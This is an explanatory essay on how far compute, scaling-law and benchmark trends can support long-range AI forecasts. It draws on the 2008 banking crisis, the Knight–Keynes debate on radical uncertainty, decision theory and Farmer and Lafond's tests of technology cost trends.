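# How far compute and scaling trends can support long-range AI forecasts

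## What a trend-based AI forecast assumes

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from measurements such as the computing power used to train the largest models, the models' test scores and the length of the tasks they finish. The forecaster plots these measurements against time, fits a line and extends it years or decades past the last data point. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, treats this as the baseline method. It looks at recent growth, identifies the causes and assumes that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it should not. What must be true for a line fitted to past data to be informative about AI in ten or thirty years?

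An AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train or run a model. Loss measures the prediction error that training reduces, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score different models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would take to do the task.

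### The chain from money to real-world ability

A forecast that predicts from spending trends that AI will change the economy makes four assumptions: that money buys more compute, that more compute and better methods lower loss, that lower loss leads to abilities that benchmarks can measure, and that those abilities lead to ones that matter in the world. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

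A forecast that extends the compute trend assumes that spending will keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year. So a large part of the growth in compute comes from bigger budgets, which depend on investors who expect a return. Epoch AI names investment as a key uncertainty in its projection.

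The step from compute to loss has the best mathematical support. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes such laws as highly predictive, at least over a limited range of extrapolation, but also cites cases where the simple versions fail. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, so forecasters often multiply compute by that gain to get "effective compute". This gain is much harder to measure than the number of chips, partly because companies keep some of their techniques secret.

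Lower loss matters only if it makes models more capable, and loss predicts test scores less reliably than compute predicts loss. According to Epoch AI, once models show the first signs of progress on a task, more compute improves their scores fairly predictably in most cases. But if every model so far scores at the level of random guessing, there is no trend to extend, and no one can tell from the data how much more compute it will take for scores to start rising. Even when scores do rise, compute explains only part of the variation across models. On GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, training compute accounts for a little under half of it (an R² of 0.45).

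*From AGI to ASI* allows that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. A forecaster could therefore predict the compute available in 2040 exactly and still not know how fast capabilities would grow.

Forecasters most often misunderstand each other about the last link, from measured abilities to effects in the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it begins to change productivity or labour markets, which can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors,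 so that lag may be a poor guide to AI, but AI can also do well on tests without helping an individual worker. The review cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

The same gap appears in forecasts of AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, the median was 2116. Trends in compute or test scores are much more direct evidence about the first date than about the second.

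Public debate over whether AI is "hitting a wall" tends to conflate three possible failures, which Epoch AI distinguishes. The first is that scaling laws stop predicting loss, and Epoch AI finds little public evidence of this. The second is that loss keeps falling but performance on useful tasks disappoints. On this point, Epoch AI judges that the first models trained on clearly more compute than GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) were broadly on trend. The third is that scaling still works but the next step up becomes harder to fund, power or supply with data. Epoch AI finds this last claim compelling, although it expects none of these constraints to clearly stop the growth of training compute before 2030.

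Later links in the chain also affect earlier ones. Investors pay for more compute because they expect the resulting abilities to earn money, so disappointing results can cut off funding for the next round. The compute trend is therefore less independent of the later links than it looks on a graph, and a forecaster cannot take spending as given while treating only those links as uncertain.

Forecasters draw on the chain in four broad ways:

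- Trend extrapolation extends a measured quantity, such as compute, benchmark scores or the time horizon, at its past rate of change.
- Compute-based models estimate how much compute some level of AI would require and compare it with how much will be available each year.
- Expert panels, taken broadly to include surveys and crowd-forecasting sites, collect people's judgments about dates and probabilities.
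- Scenarios describe in detail how events could unfold, often without a probability for each version.

Extrapolation also influences the other three methods. A compute-based model needs a projection of available compute, and panellists and scenario writers look at the same trend graphs as other forecasters.

### Straight lines and stationarity

Quantities that grow by multiplication are awkward to plot. On an ordinary graph they lie flat along the axis for years and then leave the top of the page. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Anything that multiplies by the same factor every year becomes a straight line. If compute starts at *C*₀ and multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* years

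log *C*(*t*) = log *C*₀ + *t* × log *g*

and the slope of the line is log *g*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts *g* at 5 for the training compute of frontier language models. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or about 0.7 of a power of ten each year.

A straight line of this kind describes the past. Extending it into the future requires a further assumption, based on the statistical idea of stationarity. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. Training compute is not stationary, because it keeps rising, but its growth rate might be. The textbook gives the similar example of Google's share price in 2015, which rose unevenly and was not stationary, although its day-to-day changes were stationary.

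Forecasters of compute can make the same move. They take the logarithm, look at the change from each year to the next, and treat those changes as draws from one unchanging distribution. A simple model of this kind is the random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *c* + *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of compute, *c* is its average yearly change, and *ε* is that year's random deviation from the average change. *Stationarity and differencing*, a set of Duke University course notes, describes the next step as predicting that the statistical properties of the series will be the same in the future as they were in the past. For compute, the forecast therefore assumes that *c* will be the same over the next fifteen years as it was in the years covered by the data.

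Statisticians can test for stationarity, but only in data they already have. A straight-looking record is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a random walk typically shows long stretches of apparent trend and then changes direction suddenly and unpredictably, according to OTexts. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolating AI progress assumes continuity, so it cannot predict the breakthroughs or plateaus that would change the trend. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate, as opposed to scatter around the same line.

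The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. On a log scale, the slope of the compute trend is therefore the sum of the slopes of these three factors, each of which has its own cause and possibly its own limit. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The trend would reach that ceiling around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x (5 divided by 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster, but we can't tell from past data whether they will, because run length was still growing in those years.

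### How span magnifies error

Even if the trend continues unbroken, a forecast can be wrong because the forecaster has the slope slightly wrong. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, so 4x and 5x are both reasonable estimates from the same data. The table compares these two rates using compounding alone.

| Years ahead | Total growth at 4x a year | Total growth at 5x a year | Ratio |
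|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 9.8 million | 9 |
| 15 | 1.1 billion | 31 billion | 28 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 808 |

Over three years, the choice of growth rate hardly matters, because the forecasts differ by a factor of 2, which is less than half a year's growth at either rate. Over fifteen years, they differ by a factor of 28. Random variation causes less error because good and bad years partly cancel. In the random walk with drift, the typical error from this variation on the logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of years. An error in the slope repeats in the same direction every year, so it grows in proportion to the number of years.

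An error in the growth rate seems to matter less when forecasting a date than when forecasting a quantity. Compute growing 4x a year reaches the 5x trend's year-15 level only about two and a half years later. A forecast of when compute will reach a threshold can therefore tolerate a modest error in the slope, provided that the forecaster knows where the threshold is and the slope stays constant.

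A break in the trend causes much larger forecast errors than uncertainty about its current slope. Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, and that their growth will depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. It estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5x a year. As an illustration, suppose training compute grows 5x a year for three more years and 2.5x a year after that. It would then take until year 24 to reach the level that the original forecast predicted for year 15, and the forecast for year 15 would be too high by a factor of about 4,100. A forecaster can see in the data that the slope might be 4x or 5x, but cannot see a break that is still three years away.

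The kind of uncertainty around a forecast therefore matters. Risk, in the economist Frank Knight's sense, is uncertainty whose odds we can calculate from theory or past frequencies. Radical uncertainty, a term used by John Kay and Mervyn King, is uncertainty that we cannot express as probabilities over a known list of outcomes. Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The interval from 4x to 6x describes growth since 2020, so it does not include the chance that growth will change.

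### What counts as long-range

Long-range forecasts have no agreed definition, as the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes, but ten years or more is a common threshold and a sensible one for AI. Muehlhauser (2019) used it in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which looked for the track record of such forecasts for a grantmaking organisation and found very little. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge right or wrong. One from 1964 expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or whether any machine built so far would. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. The best-designed forecasting studies covered much shorter spans, and most questions in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months.

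Forecasters have tested most AI trends over about one to four years. Training compute has the longest record, having grown roughly 4x a year since 2010. Epoch AI reports that extending this trend in 2020 could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. This is a real success for the method, but the test covered only four years, was done in hindsight, and involved the part of the forecast that is easiest to measure.

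Later links in the chain have been tested over shorter periods or not yet tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, extends its trend by three years, but calls the result naive and warns that slower growth in compute could make it wrong. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a plateau is a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. It concedes that its estimates, like METR's for the time horizon, come from in-sample evaluation, which scores a curve on the same data used to fit it. Two curves can score equally well on that test and still give different forecasts for the year after the data end.

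## The 2008 financial crisis and the argument from radical uncertainty

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, large banks estimated their risks much as forecasters now extend AI trends. They measured how prices had moved in recent years and assumed that prices would keep moving that way. Their forecasts failed badly, even though the banks had plenty of data and many of the forecasts reached only one day ahead. Economists who doubt that the odds of future events can be calculated treat the crisis as a leading example.

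### What the banks' models missed

The banks' main tool was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. At the usual 99% level, a bank should lose more than its VaR on two or three trading days a year. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that the Swiss bank UBS did so on 29 days in 2007. If the VaR had been correct and such days were independent, the chance of 29 or more in a year would be below one in 10²⁰. The trade-press report *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* adds that UBS had previously had no such day since 1998, although a correct model would have produced about 20 between 1999 and 2006. So the bank's VaR was too high in the calm years and far too low in 2007.

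Goldman Sachs had a similar problem in August 2007, when its chief financial officer, David Viniar, had to explain why one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. He told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical size of a day's movement. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare a 25-standard-deviation loss would be if daily losses followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. The table compares these results with the same calculation for a distribution with much heavier tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation).

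| Size of one-day loss | Expected once every (bell curve) | Expected once every (heavy tails) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days | 49 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years | 6.6 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

The two curves give almost the same probability for losses of two standard deviations, which happen several times a year, but completely different probabilities for losses that can destroy a bank. A risk manager with a few years of ordinary data could easily pick the wrong curve and see no sign of the mistake. Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails as irrelevant, arguing that moving the decimal point by a hundred places would make no practical difference to such a tiny probability. With tails as heavy as these, it moves by about 132 places, and a very old bank might expect to see a 25-standard-deviation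 day.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, applies Bayes' rule to claims like Viniar's. Bayes' rule is a formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis after a new observation. Suppose an investor is 99.9999% sure of the bell curve and the heavy-tailed curve is the only alternative. After a single 25-standard-deviation day, the probability of the bell curve falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁷. The investor should conclude that the bank's model was wrong rather than that the bank was unlucky.

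But heavy tails don't explain several such days in a row. If days were independent, even the heavy-tailed curve would produce three in succession only once in more than a trillion years. Goldman's standard deviation more likely came from a quiet period and no longer described the market.

In *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the quiet period from October 1998 to June 2007 with records that in some cases went back to the 17th century. Over the long run, the standard deviation of UK economic growth was 4 times as large as in the quiet period, while that of inflation was 7 times as large and that of earnings 12 times. Regulators required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year downturn. The worst fall in output in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but the average one-in-25-year fall over the full record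 was 3.8%.

A longer record would therefore have helped the banks anticipate ordinary market risk, but it would have helped less with the new securities that caused the largest losses at UBS. Banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, with the safest taking losses last. To rate those layers, credit agencies had to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default at the same time. Jorion explains that they based this estimate on a period of rising house prices, when few borrowers defaulted together, and so gave their top rating to layers that were much riskier than that rating implied.

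UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion. Its value-at-risk (VaR) and stress tests relied on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) found management failures as well as statistical ones. UBS had considered harsher assumptions for its models and discarded them as unrealistic. The bank's own analysts published evidence that the mortgage market was deteriorating, although they did not expect top-rated securities to suffer. Some competitors began reducing their exposure in late 2006. Haldane recalls a banker explaining that firms ran only mild stress tests because staff had no incentive to show managers a severe one. In such a crisis, the banker said, they would probably lose their bonuses and the government would have to step in anyway.

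Some of the error came from choosing a short, calm sample when a longer one existed, and some came from ignoring warnings, so the crisis does not show that nobody could have estimated the danger. But the banks' experience shows that a forecaster can have thousands of observations, a precise model and a good recent record and still be wrong about tomorrow.

### Knight, Keynes, and Kay and King

The philosophical argument long predates the crisis. Knight (1921) made it in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* as part of an explanation of why businesses earn profits. He distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Calculating the odds requires knowing how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases.

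An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes two ways to get that knowledge. With a perfect die, anyone can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. With fire damage, an insurer has to count how many buildings burn, and this works only if the buildings are alike enough to belong in one group. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Neither method works for many business decisions, because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Knight thought profit was a reward for making such decisions well.

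Knight also conceded that when someone faces a single decision in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act, a point that people who cite him often leave out. In his account, the person will form an estimate, express it as something like "a successes in b trials", and act on it.

John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and argued that in many cases this relation has no numerical value. Sometimes we can't even say which of two conclusions is more probable. In a 1937 article he wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some things, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Because people must act anyway, they fall back on conventions,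 such as relying on the present as a guide to the future more than past experience justifies. Extending a trend is a more careful version of that convention, and a forecast of AI in 2045 involves both the long span and the new invention in his examples.

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the argument after the crisis. *Embrace radical uncertainty* describes a debate between 1920 and 1950 in which Knight and Keynes lost to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who held that probabilities could describe all uncertainty. Kay and King think the wrong side won, partly because its mathematics was convenient. Their book *Radical Uncertainty* followed in 2020. They put more weight than Knight did on our limited ability even to describe what might happen, although Knight mentioned events so "revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts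 as an error of judgment.

### Three claims that need separate answers

People who appeal to radical uncertainty often run together three different claims:

- **No frequency.** A unique event belongs to no group of similar cases, so it has no past frequency from which to calculate its odds.
- **A changing process.** The process that produces the data changes over time, so past frequencies may not apply to the future. In statistical terms, the process is not stationary.
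- **An open list.** Nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so nobody can divide probability among them.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Next year's World Cup final will be a unique match, but only two teams can win it. If someone secretly swaps a fair die for a loaded one halfway through a game, the throws are repeated and we know every possible outcome, but we can no longer infer the odds from the early throws. We may be unable to list everything people will do with a new invention, even if it improves at a steady rate.

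The losses of 2007 happened mainly because the process that generates prices changed. The banks had long series of daily prices and knew that prices could fall, but they were wrong about how far prices would fall and how many would fall together. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of quantitative finance, examines an automated share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007. The loss was a seven-standard-deviation event based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. According to the paper, a longer history of share returns would have done little to explain the loss, because even infinite data cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from a changing market.

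The autumn of 2008 provides better examples of an open list. Jorion's "unknown unknowns" of that year include the sudden restrictions on short-selling (betting that a price will fall), which disrupted the strategies funds used to protect themselves, and the spread of losses after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. To predict who would lose money, a bank would have needed to know who its trading partners dealt with, and who those firms dealt with in turn.

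### Why economic processes change

One cause of such change, which economists have studied in detail, is that people respond to policies and forecasts. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that economic models fitted to past data were a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. The numbers in such a model summarise how people behaved under the old policy, and people will behave differently once they understand the new one. Suppose that past data show low unemployment whenever inflation is high. If a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms may come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, leaving unemployment where it was.

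The banks' risk models created a similar problem. Measured volatility was low from 2004 to 2006, and Jorion writes that many financial institutions therefore entered 2007 with a lot of borrowed money. This borrowing made the system more fragile, so relying on the calm data helped make those data a poor guide to what followed.

AI trends depend on human choices too. Investors read projections of compute before deciding how much to spend, and governments may restrict training because of what it is forecast to produce. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AI progress can therefore help to sustain or stop the trend it describes. AI systems that do AI research could also change the rate of progress directly.

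In work from the late 1990s onward, Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that serious failures in economic forecasting come mainly from shifts in the average level or growth rate of a series. Other flaws, such as leaving out a variable or estimating a number imprecisely, matter much less. After the average growth rate shifts, a model that keeps pulling its predictions back to the old rate can do worse than simply assuming no change from the latest figure, even if the forecaster understands the economy well.

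Their practical advice is to use methods that adapt quickly after a break. This works well for a forecaster who issues a new forecast every quarter, but it does little for someone who needs a forecast for 2045 today. Quick adaptation also has a drawback even at short range, because a method that responds to every change in growth will treat one unusual year as a new trend.

### The case for giving odds anyway

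Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets the person would accept, and denied that it has to be a frequency. In a 1926 essay, Ramsey argued that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to AGI arriving by 2040 and a 60% probability to it not arriving by then. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. She spends $1.20 and is certain to get back $1.

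De Finetti developed the same idea independently. Savage went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that he thought any rational person's choices should meet, such as being consistent about which option is better. He then proved that a person whose choices meet them all acts as if they had exact probabilities for every event and chose the option with the best average result. On this view, someone who refuses to state a probability still acts as if they had one. For example, a government that spends nothing to prepare for an event acts as if the event were very unlikely or the preparation of little use.

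Savage limited this method to "small worlds", simplified decisions in which someone has already described the relevant possibilities and the result of each option in each of them. He thought it ridiculous to try to plan a whole life this way, and impossible to plan even a picnic. Kay and King's argument is therefore partly a complaint that later economists ignored this limit.

Daniel Ellsberg challenged the theory even within a small world. In a 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on red or on black, and many people prefer red. You can then bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and many of the same people prefer "black or yellow". If they had exact probabilities, preferring red would imply

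*P*(red) > *P*(black)

while preferring "black or yellow" would imply

*P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow)

and therefore *P*(black) > *P*(red). No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, and many don't change their minds when someone points out the conflict. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was one of them.

Knight had considered a similar urn and wrote that a man who knows only that it holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's choices suggest that people can instead treat a known one-in-three chance differently from one they assume only because they have no idea of the odds.

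Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this into a formal theory in 1989. A person in their theory has a set of probability distributions, judges each option by its worst average result across the set, and picks the option whose worst result is best:

choose the option *f* that maximises min over *p* in *C* of *E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)]

Here *C* is the set of distributions the person takes seriously, *u* measures how good an outcome is, and *E*ₚ is the average under distribution *p*. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black could win with probability as low as 0, so red is better. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" could win with probability as low as 1/3, so the first is better. The theory therefore predicts both of the common choices.

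This position falls between Savage's and Keynes's. A forecaster can say that the chance of an event lies between 10% and 40% without claiming to know where, and can still make a decision. Critics object that judging by the worst case is too cautious, because a single very pessimistic distribution in the set can determine the choice. The decision also depends on who picks the set. UBS tested several scenarios, but its staff had already excluded the severe ones.

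### How the claims fare against the replies

The easiest objection to answer is that a unique event has no frequency. A probability doesn't need one if it is a degree of belief, and Knight agreed that people act on such estimates. But frequencies let us check whether a forecaster's estimates are reliable. Someone who says "70%" about a thousand questions should be right about 700 times. Nobody can check a single forecast this way, so Ramsey's argument shows that the forecast can be coherent but gives us no reason to trust it.

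The objection also applies only weakly to trends. Although the amount of compute used in AI training in 2040 is a one-off outcome, each year's growth is part of a series. A forecaster can also use the errors in past forecasts of other technologies to set a range. It is debatable whether chips or solar panels are similar enough to AI to be grouped with it, but insurers face the same problem when deciding which buildings to group together.

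The claim that the process itself changes is harder to answer. De Finetti showed how someone who starts only with beliefs can learn from frequencies, but his theorem requires the person to regard the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A forecaster who thinks that growth may slow as budgets run out cannot treat yearly growth rates as exchangeable. She can still give odds by adding the chance of a break in the trend to her model, but that chance is hard to estimate well.

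Suppose a trend has held for fifteen years without a break, and the chance of a break is the same every year but unknown. Two standard starting assumptions for someone who claims to know nothing in advance are the uniform prior, which treats every value of that chance as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values close to 0 or 1.

| Further years | Chance of no break, equal weights | Chance of no break, Jeffreys prior |
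|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 91% |
| 15 | 52% | 71% |
| 30 | 35% | 58% |

Over three years the two answers are close, and either would support a decision to rely on the trend. Over thirty years one forecaster thinks a break is more likely than not and the other thinks the opposite, although both use the same data and model. So Savage is right that anyone can state a probability for the trend in thirty years' time, but that probability depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed before looking at the data. A range such as 35% to 58% better reflects what the evidence supports, though even this range depends on the assumption that the risk of a break stays constant. If a known limit lies ahead, such as the maximum useful length of a training run, the risk rises as the trend approaches it.

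The open-list claim raises a different difficulty. A forecaster can sensibly reserve some probability, say 10%, for "something I haven't thought of", so that the other probabilities don't add up to 100%. But to learn from new evidence, the forecaster has to know how likely that evidence would be under each hypothesis, and nobody can estimate this for a hypothesis that nobody has described. The reserved 10% is also of little use for planning, since nobody can tell from it what to prepare for.

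For a measured quantity, though, the list of possible outcomes is complete. Training compute in 2040 will be some positive number, and so will the length of task that a model can finish. The objection applies when a forecaster tries to predict what such a number will mean for the world.

### The argument applied to AI

The best-known use of these ideas in AI policy concerns the probability of human extinction, often called p(doom). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or personal judgment. They say frequencies are unavailable because no past event is similar enough. Forecasters have drawn comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan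 and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They say theory is unavailable too. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because the problem is purely physical, but nobody has a comparable model of AI and the societies that build it.

Forecasters are left to rely on judgment, but extinction forecasts are especially hard to check, as Tim Harford explains in a September 2026 *Financial Times* column about p(doom). Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, improved the field by making people state a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. If the outcome is everyone's death, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Forecasting smaller disasters as well is a partial remedy. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes, starting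 at a thousand deaths, so that people can use the results for the smaller disasters to judge how far to trust the estimates for the larger ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities to justify public policy, where a government owes an explanation to the people its policies burden, but not to producing them as research. They also exempt quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that produces AI forecasts. It would therefore be a mistake to cite their essay against a projection of compute or test scores, though one of its premises does apply to such projections. They write that a forecast's accuracy depends on the degree to which the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the future one. A three-year extension of the compute trend relies on a very similar process, while a thirty-year extension has to cover changes in budgets,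 chips and methods that could make the process quite different.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, treated the dispute as a communication problem. In a 2023 essay on what he called "Knightian norms", he argued that people worried about AI often state probabilities that outsiders think no current method could justify, whatever the number. Someone who announces a 90% chance of catastrophe then ends up arguing about the philosophy of probability instead of AI. Ngo advised making claims that people with different views of uncertainty could discuss, for example that the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore.

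Some critics replied that the disagreement is philosophical and that better wording won't remove it. Others accepted most of the practical advice that comes with Knight's view, such as using wider ranges and expecting surprises, but said that people who use probabilities can already follow it. They also pointed out that doubting a model is not automatically a reason to think catastrophe less likely. That depends on what you would believe without the model, and someone who would still be worried should stay worried. This last reply seems right, and it applies in both directions. A forecaster who loses confidence in a trend should be less certain about the future, but she hasn't learned whether progress will be faster or slower than the trend predicts.

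The critics also asked people who invoke Knight to explain why a particular thing is unpredictable and how far ahead it becomes so. That is a fair demand, and for trends an objector can meet it by naming the budget, resource or feedback that would break the trend and estimating when it would start to matter.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the open list, which it associates with Kay and King rather than Knight. Its model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one government exercise, they estimate their losses from a radioactive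 car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta.

The method improves on using past disasters alone, at least in the mathematical model and under its assumptions about the cost of producing scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot eliminate the deeper uncertainty. Adding up the probabilities of separate imagined disasters covers only those on the list, and no one knows how much to add for the rest. The underwriters also need some basis for their numbers. A more detailed scenario makes the damage easier to estimate, but not necessarily the chance that it will happen. Planners can also compare options across many futures without giving each future a probability.

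The three claims affect AI forecasts differently. The lack of a past frequency is a serious objection to precise odds of extinction, but only a minor one to trends that already have years of data. The open list also matters most for the odds of catastrophe, since a forecaster has to add up the ways things could go wrong. The changing process is the main threat to forecasts of compute and capabilities, and it becomes more serious the longer the forecast.

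An accurate trend forecast can still be less useful than it looks when the list of possible outcomes is open. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to what kinds of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Even if their figure had been exactly right, they could not have learned from it that customers would buy much of that power in laptops and game consoles.

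## Chips, solar panels and aircraft: technology trends that held or broke

Trend forecasts fail when the process that produced the past data changes. For technologies, we can partly measure how often that happens, because companies, governments and researchers have recorded the cost of computer memory, chemicals, solar panels and many other products for decades. A forecaster can take each past year, extend the trend using only the data available then, and compare the forecast with later costs.

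### Scoring thousands of old forecasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, using the same form for all of them but letting the rate of decline and the amount of noise vary.

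Farmer and Lafond made each forecast by taking the average yearly change in cost over a set number of previous years (only five in most tests) and extending it from the latest cost. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for spans of up to 20 years, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

The error in such a forecast combines accumulated noise with a mistake in the estimated slope. If *K* is the standard deviation of one year's noise and *t* is the number of years ahead, the accumulated noise has a variance (average squared size) of *K*²*t*. The estimate of the average yearly change has a variance of *K*²/*m*, which over *t* years adds *K*²*t*²/*m* to the variance of the forecast. Adding these and taking the square root gives the typical error on the logarithmic scale:

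*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Suppose that *K* is 0.2 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and *m* is 15. Four years ahead, one standard deviation is 0.2 × √(4 + 16/15), or about 0.45 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2.8. Fifteen years ahead, it is 0.2 × √30, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 12. Roughly one outcome in three would be more than one standard deviation from the forecast.

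This example is a little noisier than any of the computer hardware in the data. In the same units, *K* was about 0.10 for transistors and 0.17 for memory chips, but 0.36 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also tended to be noisier, so the steepest trends are not the safest to extend.

The real errors were larger than this formula predicts, with an average squared error about twice the prediction. The formula assumes that each year's noise is independent, but good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by assuming that 63% of each year's random shock carries over into the next. The table shows one standard deviation with and without the correction, for the same example.

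| Years ahead | Independent noise | Corrected for runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 12 | 30 |
| 30 (beyond the main test) | 79 | 370 |

With the correction, errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicted. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of past data, up to 16. If rates of progress had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. So the economists' objection is too strong if it means that past technology trends are no guide to future ones. Some of the 53 trends broke, and the scores include the resulting errors, but the breaks were not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless.

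The evidence is weaker than 6,391 forecasts might suggest. Many of them cover overlapping years of the same technology, and Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% figure because it matched the errors they were trying to explain. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted, although few of the histories were long enough to test this well.

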